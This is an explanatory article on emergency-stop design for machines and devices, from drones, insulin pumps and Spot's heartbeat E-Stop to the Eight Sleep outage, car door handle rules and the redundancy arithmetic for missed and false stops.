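Standards for machines that have to balance are still being written. BSI, the British standards body, said in a proposal that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address such machines. The resulting ISO draft, *Robotics* (ISO/CD 25785-1), covers industrial mobile robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft on which the committee's members were still consulting, so manufacturers could not yet treat it as a settled standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began on 9 January 2026.

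The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover home humanoids such as 1X's NEO, although one could fall on a child in a living room. For robots outside industry, the draft refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

### A drone in flight

A drone with several rotors falls when its motors stop. From 50 m, ignoring air resistance, it would reach the ground in 3.2 seconds at about 31 m/s, or 113 km/h. But cutting the motors is right if the drone is on the ground and someone's fingers are near the rotors, so a stop button with one fixed effect can't serve both situations.

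| Situation | Least harmful state within reach | What the stop should do |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, with a hand near the rotors | Rotors still | Cut motor power at once |
| Above an empty field | Landed directly below | Descend, then cut power |
| Above a busy road | Landed on clear ground | Fly clear, descend, then cut power |
| Above a lake, with enough battery | Landed on the shore | Fly to the shore, descend, then cut power |
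| Out of control and heading for a crowd | Down before it gets there | Cut power, and release a parachute if there is one |

The table omits hovering because it only delays the choice between landing and returning. Suppose a drone is 2 km from its landing site, flies at 10 m/s and has four minutes of battery left. The flight back takes 200 seconds, so the drone can hover for only 40 seconds before it must leave. A stop command that makes the drone hover should therefore also start a countdown. When the countdown ends, the drone should land or return without waiting for the operator to respond.

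The last row is the hardest to automate, because an out-of-control drone may have wrong position data. This is a reason to give the pilot a separate way to cut the motors, using an action that is hard to do by accident. The pilot then has to consider the consequences of cutting the motors, whereas an emergency stop under ISO 13850 is meant to be used without having to weigh the consequences. For an aircraft, some of that deliberation seems unavoidable.

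### An automatic insulin pump

An automatic insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can make someone with diabetes unconscious within hours or less. But a person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, so turning the pump off is only safe briefly. If it stays off, their blood can become dangerously acidic over several hours.

A stop also can't remove insulin that is already in the body. Suppose a person's glucose is 8 mmol/L and they have two units of unneeded insulin still to act. If each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, their level is heading for 3 mmol/L, well below the usual threshold for low blood sugar of 3.9. Suspending a background flow of one unit an hour for an hour would eventually raise the level by 2.5 mmol/L, but part of the effect would come too late. The person also needs to eat sugar, so the pump's alarm should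 include that instruction.

The right stop action depends on what has gone wrong. If glucose is low or falling quickly, the insulin pump should suspend delivery for a limited time. If the sensor has failed or the controller is calculating bad doses, the pump should switch from automatic dosing to a background rate that the patient and doctor set beforehand. If the pump itself is stuck delivering insulin, software commands are unreliable, so the patient has to disconnect the pump from their body. They then need another source of insulin within a few hours.

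A factory press should stay stopped until someone resets it, because an unexpected start can injure someone. The same rule would be harmful for an insulin pump, because an unexpected lack of insulin can also injure the patient, who may be too sleepy or confused to restart the pump. A temporary suspension should therefore end by itself, with an alarm, unless the latest glucose readings give a reason to extend it.

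### Interrupting an action midway

In each of these cases the right response depends on how far the device has got. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, argues that physical actions are not "atomic", a computing term for an operation that happens either completely or not at all. A database can cancel a half-finished payment and restore the old balance, but a robot can't unpour half a bucket of acid. The article therefore proposes that engineers define approved exit states for industrial robots, the conditions in which a robot may end an action when it loses permission to continue.

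A robot may lose permission to continue without any fault or hazard, for example when a supervisor cancels its task or its authorization expires. It then usually has time for an orderly exit, which an emergency wouldn't allow.

Suppose the bakery buys a robot that loads trays into the oven. If someone withdraws permission while it is carrying a tray across the room, it can stop and hold the tray level. If the tray is halfway through the oven door, stopping would leave the arm in the heat and the door open, so the robot should pull the tray out. If it has begun to release the tray inside the oven, it should finish, take its arm out and close the door.

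Some plants already have part of such a plan. Gill-Lakhowal points to PackML and ISA-88, which define standard operating states for packaging machines and batch processes, and to the "fail positions" that valves take when they lose power. These may not cover every action of an autonomous robot, so engineers should check which ones they do.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. If a dangerous moment takes up a fraction *f* of the cycle, the chance that *n* random interruptions all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In a 20-second loading cycle, the tray might be in the doorway for 2 seconds, and 29 interruptions would give a 95% chance of hitting that stage. If letting go takes 0.2 seconds, the same chance of hitting it requires about 300. Engineers can hit short stages sooner by aiming tests at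 them, but random timing can also expose a dangerous moment that nobody suspected.

Exit states could be abused. If a robot's approved exit is always to finish the job, it can't really be stopped. Someone who sees a cleaning robot carrying off a hearing aid, for example, doesn't want it to complete the delivery. Each exit needs a time limit, and the emergency stop has to work during the exit. The records Gill-Lakhowal proposes would help to expose abuse by showing how quickly the withdrawal reached the actuator, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout the action.

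### The EU Machinery Regulation

Many of these design choices will soon be legal duties in Europe. The Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that an EU law on AI that took effect in July 2026 did not change this date. Under that law, a further act due by 2 August 2028 will move the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation.

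The regulation excludes cars, aircraft and most household appliances, so it probably does not cover a robot vacuum. The appliance exclusion does not apply to electrically operated furniture, so the regulation can cover a motorized bed.

The European Union requires at least one emergency stop on machines covered by its rules, with exceptions much like those in ISO 13850. The control must be clearly visible, quick to reach and usable in every operating mode. It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. If machines work together, it must also stop any linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The rules on latching, resetting and treating the stop as a backup match those in ISO 13850.

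A mobile machine's travelling function has its own braking rules and is exempt from the regulation's section on stopping, including the emergency stop. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected validation signal fails to arrive in time. "Immediately" is easy to interpret for a tracked digger, but a balancing robot may need to take another step before it can stop without falling over.

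The regulation also introduces rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines remotely. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends the supervisor accurate information about its movements and an alert when something needs attention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must still carry out its own safety functions while following these orders, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

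The supervisor may use these commands only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and when its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting or moving a machine, but it could cause trouble because, read literally, it also covers stopping. A supervisor whose camera feed had just failed would lose the remote stop when they might most want it. The likely remedy is for the machine to treat a lost view as an inactive supervisory function and stop by itself. This response is not explicit in the European Union's text, so manufacturers should build it in and test it by disconnecting the camera while the machine is moving.

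## Building the path from the button to the actuator

A stop command can travel through a mechanical linkage, a wire, a local radio link or a server on the internet. A single garage door opener could have all four. Its motor pulls a trolley along a rail, and the trolley raises or lowers the door.

The mechanical release on a garage door opener is a cord that hangs from the trolley. Pulling it unhooks the door from the motor, which may keep running but no longer moves the door. Springs balance most of the door's weight, so a person can lift it by hand. If a spring has broken, the unhooked door can fall.

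A hard-wired switch cuts power to the motor. On a large motor, it usually works through a contactor, a heavy-duty relay whose contacts stay closed only while current flows through a coil. Pressing the button breaks the coil's circuit, and a spring pulls the contacts apart. Contacts sometimes weld together, so designers of more dangerous machines put two contactors in series and check that both open.

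A handheld remote sends a short radio message to a receiver in the opener, which switches off the motor. A phone app may send the same command to the maker's server, then back to the house through the internet line and router, and then to the opener's Wi-Fi module and controller.

The table compares the four. The first three delays are rough figures, and the fourth is the average communication delay in Norris and colleagues' model home. The distances assume a door moving at 15 cm per second.

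| Path | What must work | Delay and door travel | Failures it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release cord | Cord, hook and springs | Almost none | Power cut, crashed controller, welded contactor, lost network |
| Hard-wired switch | Button and contactor | 0.05 s, under 1 cm | Crashed controller, lost network, cut wire (the door stops) |
| Radio remote | Remote, its battery, a clear channel, receiver and relay | 0.1 s, 1.5 cm | Lost internet or router |
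| Cloud app | Phone, its connection, account login, server, internet line, router, Wi-Fi module, controller and relay | 1.23 s, 18 cm | Release cord or wall switch out of reach |

Finding the phone, unlocking it and opening the app could take another 10 seconds, while the door moves 1.5 m. The long chain also fails more often. If each of the eight links before the relay works 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, the command gets through 0.999⁸ of the time, or about 99.2%. About one stop command in 125 would fail to reach the relay. An app is still useful to someone who has driven away and left the door closing on a bicycle, but it should not be the only way to stop the door.

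### What the stop must not depend on

A stop should not depend on the component it may have to stop. To check a design, an engineer can suppose that each part of the path in turn caused the emergency, and ask whether the stop would still reach the actuator.

The app fails this check because it depends on the controller. If the controller's software has frozen with the motor running, even a command that reaches it will have no effect. The radio remote has the same weakness if its receiver just passes the command to the controller. Many wall buttons have it too, although they look hard-wired, because they only send the controller a request. Anyone assessing a stop button therefore has to find out where its wire goes.

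A category 1 stop can't follow the rule completely, because the motor that slows the machine may be the faulty part. The timer that backs up such a stop should therefore run independently of the controller.

### Electrically released car doors

A stop may fail because of a component that nobody thinks of as part of it, such as the power supply. In a conventional car door, pulling the handle moves a rod or cable that releases the latch. In an electrically released door, the handle or button is a switch, and a small motor releases the latch. Some exterior handles sit flush with the door until another motor pushes them out. A crash or a battery fire can cut the power to both motors just when someone needs to get out.

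CBS News' *China banning hidden door handles on cars starting in 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese officials acted after fatal accidents in which electronic doors on electric cars reportedly failed and trapped people inside. Inside China Auto's *China bans fully hidden car door handles over safety concerns* (2026) names Tesla and Xiaomi among the makers whose cars were in high-profile accidents. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in 2025 into reports that Tesla's electronic handles had failed. A crash violent enough to destroy the power supply may also kill people outright, so we can't tell from the accidents alone how many lives a working handle would have saved.

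Crash tests give a better comparison. In 2024 results from the China Insurance Automotive Safety Index, cited by Inside China Auto, purely electronic hidden handles worked 67% of the time after side impacts, compared with 98% for conventional mechanical handles. The electronic handles failed about 16 times as often. Other differences between the cars may also matter, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the handles.

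Manufacturers chose the design because flush handles reduce air resistance and look futuristic. Chris Liu, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the handles are "a design and aerodynamic statement" on premium electric cars. Lower drag extends an electric car's range, but it depends on the outside of the door, so it gives no reason to omit a mechanical handle on the inside.

China's new standard, GB 48001-2026, requires mechanical handles on both the inside and the outside of every door except the tailgate. After an airbag or similar restraint has fired, or the battery has overheated dangerously, people must still be able to open the doors on the side away from the impact by mechanical means. Inside China Auto lists the main physical requirements:

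- The exterior handle must always leave a space for the hand of at least 60 × 20 × 25 mm, which rules out fully hidden designs.
- It must withstand a force of at least 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50 kg person.
- The interior handle must be visible, unobstructed and close to the edge of the door.
- Permanent symbols and lettering must identify the interior handle.

The last two matter because a mechanical release is useless to a passenger who can't find it in a smoke-filled car.

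The rules apply from 1 January 2027 to new models seeking approval. Manufacturers have until 1 January 2029 to change models that are already approved. Geely, BYD, Xiaomi and Volkswagen China were among the companies that took part in tests on more than 30 models while the standard was being prepared, so those companies had some advance notice.

Opening a locked car from outside after a crash may still depend on electricity. The outside handle must not open the door while the car is locked, or anyone could steal the contents. Something must therefore unlock the door before rescuers can open it, and in many cars that is an electric signal. A maker could have the doors unlock the moment the airbags fire, before the power has time to fail, and should test that sequence with a damaged battery.

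### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

If someone cuts the wire to a hard-wired stop, the current stops and so does the machine. A broken radio link won't stop a device that waits for a stop command, because the device can't distinguish a lost command from one that was never sent. A heartbeat solves this by letting the device run only while it keeps receiving a regular signal. Each valid signal resets a watchdog timer, which triggers the stop if it reaches its limit.

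Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, uses this method. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how the robot communicates with one or more "endpoints", which are programs on a tablet or computer that can stop it:

1. A program sends the robot a configuration, which sets how many endpoints to expect and how long each may stay silent.
2. Each endpoint registers with the robot.
3. The endpoint checks in for the first time. It has no valid answer to give yet, so the robot returns an error along with a number, called a challenge.
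4. The endpoint inverts every binary digit of the challenge, so that 1011 becomes 0100, and sends back the result with its chosen stop level.
5. If the answer is right, the robot resets that endpoint's timer. Its reply contains a new challenge for the next check-in.
6. If any timer reaches its limit, the robot no longer allows power to the motors.

Without the challenge, a faulty network device that kept repeating an old message could keep the robot running after the tablet had died. The challenge prevents this because an incorrect answer doesn't reset the timer. An attacker could calculate the inversion as easily as the tablet does, so keeping attackers out requires a separate safeguard.

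Each check-in also carries one of three stop levels. "CUT" removes motor power at once, as in a category 0 stop. "SETTLE_THEN_CUT" makes the robot try to halt and sit down before losing power, which resembles category 1. "NONE" permits motor power but does not turn the motors on, so releasing the stop does not restart the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends "SETTLE_THEN_CUT" where possible, because an abrupt cut makes Spot drop.

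In the client code that Boston Dynamics (2023) published, an endpoint checks in three times per timeout period by default, so with a 9-second timeout it sends a message every 3 seconds. One lost message does no harm, but if two in a row are lost, the next arrives just as the timeout expires. When a person presses stop, the program sends the command immediately instead of waiting for the next check-in. Stopping takes the full 9 seconds only if the link has failed. Choosing the timeout means balancing missed stops against false ones.

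A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that anyone is watching the robot. The published client sends its check-ins from a background thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program, so a tablet lying face down on a bench would keep checking in. The same could happen if the screen froze, leaving the operator with a stop button that didn't work and a robot that still had permission to move. The code lets developers require a condition before each check-in, such as that the screen is responding or that someone is holding down a switch.

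Spot can also respond to missed check-ins in stages, which is sometimes better than cutting the power immediately. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which the robot records the event after 10 seconds without a check-in, begins an automatic return after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off completely after 60. This suits a robot that loses its signal behind a thick wall, since it can come back by itself. It is less suitable when the robot may be pushing against someone, because the motors stay powered for the first 25 seconds.

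These protections depend on how the owner sets them up. Spot's motors would not run without a working software stop until version 3.3 of its software made the stop optional. One type of endpoint has its communications checked in firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, but even there the timeout can be set as high as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. A robot with that setting has a heartbeat, but if the operator's tablet broke, the heartbeat would not stop the robot for most of a day.

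Spot also has a physical button at the rear that cuts motor power, as DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* explains. Any active stop, whether hardware or software, keeps power from the motors. The button works without a tablet or radio link, but someone has to get within arm's length of a misbehaving robot to press it, while the software stop works from a distance.

### The Eight Sleep outage

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools the sleeper, and a motorized base that raises parts of the bed. In October 2025, Pod owners learned how much of the control path lay outside their homes.

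The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, in a group of Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automatic system that maintains DNS records, which let computers look up a service's network address by name. Two copies of an updating program were running at once. One had fallen behind and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left an empty record for DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. The automatic system couldn't repair the record.

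Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. Part of the delay came from a mechanism similar to a heartbeat. AWS's management system has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and the leases had been expiring during the outage. So many needed renewal at once that they expired again before the system could finish. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines before the system could catch up. Programs already running on the servers were unaffected, because an expired lease only prevented new ones from starting. If AWS had shut down every server that lost its lease, the outage would have been far worse.

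The outage hit Eight Sleep's customers on the US East Coast at almost 3 a.m. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds kept heating at full strength and others stayed in a sitting position. One woman unplugged hers. Most of these accounts fit a bed that held its last temperature and position when it lost contact with the server. But BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes a user who complained that one side of the bed had "set itself to 110 f" (43°C) and would not turn down. Perhaps a scheduled change had arrived just before the connection failed.

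In these accounts, unplugging the bed was the only way to stop it that didn't depend on Eight Sleep or Amazon. This ended the heating but could not lower a raised base, because lowering it takes power.

Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologized on the Monday evening and promised to make the product outage-proof. The company began shipping an "outage mode" the next day. Its engineers describe the result, Backup Mode, in *Making the Pod outage-proof*. The app connects to the nearest paired Pod over Bluetooth. The owner can then turn the Pod on or off, change its temperature, and silence alarms and other sounds. If only the home Wi-Fi has failed, the owner can also move the base to any position, but during a cloud outage the base can only go flat. Bedtime schedules and automatic temperature adjustment don't work in either case.

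| What has failed | Whether Backup Mode helps |
|---|---|
| Eight Sleep's cloud service | Yes, once the company's staff switch it on for the affected Pods |
| Home Wi-Fi | Yes, automatically after five minutes |
| The owner's phone | No |
| The Pod's own hardware or control software | No |

The company announced the update for Pods 3, 4 and 5, starting with protection against cloud outages.

Backup Mode is an improvement because it replaces a cloud path with a local radio path. But in a cloud outage, someone at Eight Sleep still has to notice the problem and activate it, possibly in the middle of the night. Eight Sleep's account doesn't explain how that instruction reaches a Pod whose usual server is down. The Pod would be safer if it always accepted local commands, or if it started accepting them by itself when the server stopped responding, as it does when the Wi-Fi fails.

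A watchdog timer could also protect someone who sleeps through the failure. If the Pod received no signal from the server for, say, ten minutes, it could return to a neutral temperature. Lowering the base automatically would be riskier, since it could trap a hand or leave someone lying flat who needs to sit up to breathe. The base should move only when a person presses a control, ideally a button on the bed.

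The Bluetooth fix does not let a phone control a hub that has stopped working, whatever the cause. *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs* (Dent, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the company was replacing equipment after a more recent failure, a "mass bricking" incident in which Pods stopped functioning.

### Adding a stop to an existing device

Owners of a device with a poor stop may be able to add a better one. For a heater or an oven, an electrician can fit a switch in the supply cable that works regardless of the device's software. An app-controlled plug can also cut the power, but if the app goes through a cloud server, the stop still depends on software and a network connection. Neither works on a robot vacuum, which runs on its own battery.

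In *Hardware/Software Security Patches for the Internet of Things*, Stankovic, Le and colleagues propose a "smart button", a small computer with its own sensors that attaches to an existing device and monitors it for physical attacks. Nobody presses it. When it detects an attack, it could raise an alarm, correct the fault or shut the device down.

The researchers built two prototypes. The first had an accelerometer and stood in for a security camera that should never move. When they turned it to face another way, it sent an alarm to their server. The second protected a small wheeled robot that steered by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. When another robot interfered with its laser readings, the robot crashed into the attacker. The researchers then mounted a second lidar beside the original and compared the two sets of readings, allowing for the distance between the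 sensors. When they repeated the run, the robot avoided the attacker.

These were demonstrations, with no figures for false alarms or missed attacks. Neither prototype shut anything down, so the paper is better evidence for retrofitting detection than for retrofitting a stop. The second prototype also used the same kind of sensor as the robot, and an attack strong enough to disturb both could make the comparison unreliable. Stankovic and colleagues suggest using a different kind of sensor in some cases, such as a pressure gauge to check a chemical process that normally relies on temperature readings.

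Connecting the added hardware is the hardest part. A unit that only sits on top of a device can observe it without knowing how it works, but cannot stop it. Stankovic and colleagues propose that where the designer knows little about the device, the unit could connect through driver software, like an ordinary accessory. A stop sent that way would depend on the device's own operating system, which may be the part that is malfunctioning. An added unit that controls the power supply avoids this dependence. On the bakery oven, for example, a separate temperature sensor could open a contactor in the supply cable when the oven gets too hot, even if the oven's controller has crashed and the baker is asleep.

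## Balancing missed stops against false stops

An engineer can make a stop more certain by making the device react sooner to a missing signal or by adding a second path to the actuator. Both changes usually cause more false stops. A simple probability calculation gives a first estimate of how many, and measurements show where that estimate is too low.

### How long to wait for a heartbeat

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 m/s and keeps moving only while it receives a heartbeat, which its operator's tablet sends ten times a second. That makes 864,000 messages a day. The radio link loses 1% of them, each independently of the others. If the robot stops after *n* misses in a row, the expected number of false stops a day is

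864,000 × 0.99 × 0.01ⁿ

The factor of 0.99 is there because each run of misses has to follow a message that arrived. Stopping after three misses gives about 0.86 false stops a day, and stopping after five gives about one every 30 years. But waiting for five misses means that when the tablet fails, the robot starts to brake 0.2 seconds later and travels another 0.4 m in that time.

Three missed messages at this rate is a realistic limit. The remote stop on a tracked rescue robot described in *Athena* (2026) cuts the power after 300 milliseconds without a message. Factory machines often allow much shorter gaps. According to *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018), safety messages from a handheld control panel typically arrive every 4–8 milliseconds, and the machine stops after a gap of less than 30 milliseconds, or less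 than 10 for some applications. With a message every 8 milliseconds and a limit of 10 milliseconds, a single lost message stops the machine. At a loss rate of 1%, it would run for less than a second on average before stopping.

### Losses in bursts

Radio losses are rarely independent, because whatever blocks one message, such as a passing truck or a neighbour's download, often lasts long enough to block the next. For *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks*, Cena, Scanzio and Valenzano (2022) sent ten messages a second over Wi-Fi in their laboratory for a whole weekday. One channel lost 1.1% of them. If those losses had been independent, three or more consecutive losses would have occurred about once that day, and five about once in 19 years. The researchers recorded 54 runs of three or more, including one of five.

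| Misses before stopping | Distance travelled before braking, at 2 m/s | False stops a day, 1% independent losses | Runs at least this long in Cena and colleagues' weekday test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 8,554 | 8,871 |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 86 | 614 |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0.86 | 54 |
| 4 | 0.8 m | 0.0086 (one in 4 months) | 6 |
| 5 | 1.0 m | 0.000086 (one in 32 years) | 1 |

One cause of the clustering is the "beacon" that a Wi-Fi access point broadcasts every 102.4 milliseconds to announce itself. Cena and colleagues found that a message sent about that long after a lost one was also more likely to be lost. A heartbeat sent every 100 milliseconds nearly matches the beacon interval, so a designer might do better with a different or slightly irregular interval.

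Wi-Fi does not resend the type of message used in the table. When the researchers used the type that it does resend, the laboratory channels lost no messages, but resending takes time. In a six-day test at an industrial plant, the slowest message on one channel took 2.9 seconds. A robot that stops after 0.3 seconds without a message would still have stopped.

Sending heartbeats more often prevents fewer false stops than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that messages are lost independently. At 20 heartbeats a second, the robot could wait for six misses in a row and still react in 0.3 seconds. With independent losses, it would stop falsely about once in 1,600 years. But a burst of interference lasting 0.3 seconds would block all six messages and cause a false stop.

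A second radio link is more effective. When Cena and colleagues sent a copy of every message on another channel, the pair of channels lost 148 messages on the same weekday and never two in a row. *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques* (Cena, Chiavassa and Scanzio, 2025) reports a longer test that combined two links with resending. Over 26 days and 4.5 million messages, one link lost seven messages and the other lost one, but no message failed on both. Sending a second copy doubles the radio traffic, so the sender can delay it briefly and transmit it only if the first has not got through.

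Network engineers call the longest gap in communication an application can tolerate its "survival time", as *Cellular, Wide-Area, and Non-Terrestrial IoT* (2021) explains. Anyone buying a radio link for a heartbeat should ask how often gaps exceed that time at the site on a busy day, because an average loss rate doesn't show how long the gaps last.

A longer watchdog timeout matters less for a robot that is slow to stop. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid that comes to a balanced standstill when its safety messages cease. The watchdog waits up to 192 milliseconds, and the robot then takes another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop moving. The researchers, who work for Siemens, interrupted its communications 12 times in four ways, and each time it stood still within 1.3 seconds without falling. Twelve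 successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The researchers have not yet measured how often the robot stops unnecessarily.

### Adding stop channels

A stop channel is a complete path from a button or sensor to the actuator. A dangerous fault in the channel, such as a contact that has welded shut, can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. The probability of failure on demand is the average chance that the stop fails when someone needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also define it as the average share of the time between tests during which the stop is out of action.

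Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one channel and *T* the time between tests. The chance that the channel has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next, so the average is λ*T*/2. If either of two channels can stop the device, a stop is missed only when both have failed. The chance of this at time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the interval. If the device stops only when both channels signal a stop, one failure is enough to prevent it, so the average chance of a missed stop is twice that of a single channel, or λ*T*. If any two of three channels can stop the device, the failure of any of the three pairs prevents a stop, so the average is 3 × (λ*T*)²/3 = (λ*T*)².

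False stops need a separate calculation. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that the main standards for safety electronics provide no formulas for false stops. One of them, IEC 61511, still requires designers to specify a maximum rate. Ye derives the formulas from those for missed stops. Let *s* be the rate at which one channel calls for a stop without reason, and *D* the time it takes to notice and repair the fault.

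The table uses λ = 0.02 a year, or one dangerous failure in 50 years, and *T* = 1 year. For false stops it assumes *s* = 0.1 a year and *D* = 0.01 years, or about three and a half days.

| What it takes to stop the device | Probability of failure on demand | Missed stops | False-stop rate | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel | λ*T*/2 | 1 in 100 | *s* | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | (λ*T*)²/3 | 1 in 7,500 | 2*s* | One in 5 years |
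| Both of two | λ*T* | 1 in 50 | 2*s*²*D* | One in 5,000 years |
| Two of three | (λ*T*)² | 1 in 2,500 | 6*s*²*D* | One in 1,700 years |

Two contactors in series are an "either of two" arrangement, because the motor loses power when either one opens. Compared with a single contactor, they make a missed stop 75 times less likely and double the rate of false stops. Requiring both channels to agree before the machine stops makes missed stops more likely and false stops less likely, so it suits equipment for which an unnecessary stop has serious consequences and a missed one does not.

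Two-of-three voting produces fewer missed stops and fewer false stops than a single channel. It needs three channels and a circuit to compare them, and the formulas leave out failures of that circuit. It also depends on prompt repair. If one channel gets stuck signaling a stop and nobody notices, either of the other two can stop the device by itself. The device should therefore report any disagreement between channels immediately.

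Voting is suitable only for sensors and circuits. Requiring two bystanders to press two buttons would reduce accidental stops, but someone alone with the machine could no longer stop it.

These formulas are for stops needed less than about once a year. An owner who uses a stop button every day will soon notice if it fails, though possibly when they urgently need it. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller versions that include repair times and failures the device detects itself.

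### Failures that hit every channel

The figures for redundant channels assume that each channel fails independently. In practice, one flooded cabinet or one bad batch of relays can disable them all. Engineers usually allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's failures is shared. The shared failures then act like a single extra channel that nothing backs up, and for "either of two" the probability of failure on demand becomes

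((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

With β = 5%, the first term is 0.00012 and the second is 0.0005. Missed stops rise from 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 1,600, and shared failures cause four-fifths of them. With two-of-three voting, about 1 in 1,200 stops are missed, nearly three-fifths of them because of shared failures.

False stops can be shared too. If 5% of them are, two-of-three voting produces a false stop about every 180 years instead of every 1,700. The shared fraction may be different for false stops than for missed stops. For example, Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a jammed valve actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close by mistake.

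A β of 5% may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Ding and colleagues call 10% a conservative figure for their stop circuits, but every equipment group in the Norwegian data was above it. A household robot may have a lower β because it doesn't face the salt, corrosion and vibration that valves and gas detectors do on an oil platform, but two stop channels in a cheap robot may share a circuit board and a battery, which would raise it.

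At β = 20%, "either of two" misses about 1 stop in 480. That is five times better than a single channel, but the simple formula predicts a 75-fold improvement.

The two Wi-Fi channels had the same problem. If their losses had been independent, the pair would have lost about 49 messages on that weekday, but it lost 148. Cena and colleagues traced the excess to the antennas, which were about 5 cm apart, so a transmission near one channel could disturb the other. After they moved one link to a different frequency band, the losses closely matched the prediction for independent channels. The equivalent for a stop is to use two different mechanisms, such as the cord and the wall switch on a garage door, with separate power supplies. Ideally, different people would also maintain them, because someone who adjusts one wrongly will probably make the same mistake on the other.

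### What more frequent testing buys

Testing more often shortens the time a hidden failure can last. The table compares yearly and monthly tests when 5% of failures are shared.

| What it takes to stop the device | Missed stops, yearly tests | Missed stops, monthly tests | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,200 | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 24,000 | One in 5 years |
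| Both of two | 1 in 51 | 1 in 620 | One in 190 years |
| Two of three | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 23,000 | One in 180 years |

A single channel with monthly tests is about as dependable as two-of-three voting with yearly ones. For many household devices, pressing the stop button once a month is a cheaper improvement than a second channel, and it adds no false stops. (Shared failures slightly help "both of two", as exida, a safety consultancy, notes. One event that disables both channels does no more damage than one that disables either.)

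The test has to cover the whole path to the actuator. Suppose a monthly test finds 90% of dangerous failures and the rest stay hidden for the device's ten-year life. Those hidden failures alone add 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.01 to the average probability that the stop fails when needed, the same as for a single channel with complete yearly tests. A test could easily miss these failures if the owner pressed the button while the device was idle and only checked that a light came on.

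Repairs can also undo the benefit. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, operators find a fault in one of two channels and keep the plant running for a month with both disconnected. Averaged over time, these repairs contribute 0.00146 to the probability of failure on demand, nearly 60 times as much as hidden failures. Stopping the equipment during the repair would reduce that contribution to zero.

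The right interval depends on λ, which designers usually take from generic data. *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024) proposes revising the calculation as failures are recorded in the field. Makers of connected devices are well placed to do this. With one channel in each of 10,000 devices and λ = 0.02, tests should reveal about 200 failed channels a year. If they reveal 400, halving the interval returns a single channel's probability of failure on demand to its planned value.

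### When people bypass the protection

All these calculations assume the stop is connected. But Ye warns that frequent false stops undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass a safety function, temporarily or permanently. Lundteigen and Rausand also mention lost confidence, and add that restarting equipment brings extra strain and danger.

Two German surveys suggest that bypassing protective devices is common. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, collected 940 questionnaires, mainly from safety experts who dealt with metalworking companies. On average, the experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that bypassing was also widespread on newer machines.

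*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports a later survey that covered more industries. The 839 respondents, who answered between 2020 and 2022, estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10%. The drop from 37% does not prove that defeating became less common, because the first survey counted protective devices, not machines. Both surveys relied on estimates by people who were interested enough in safety to answer.

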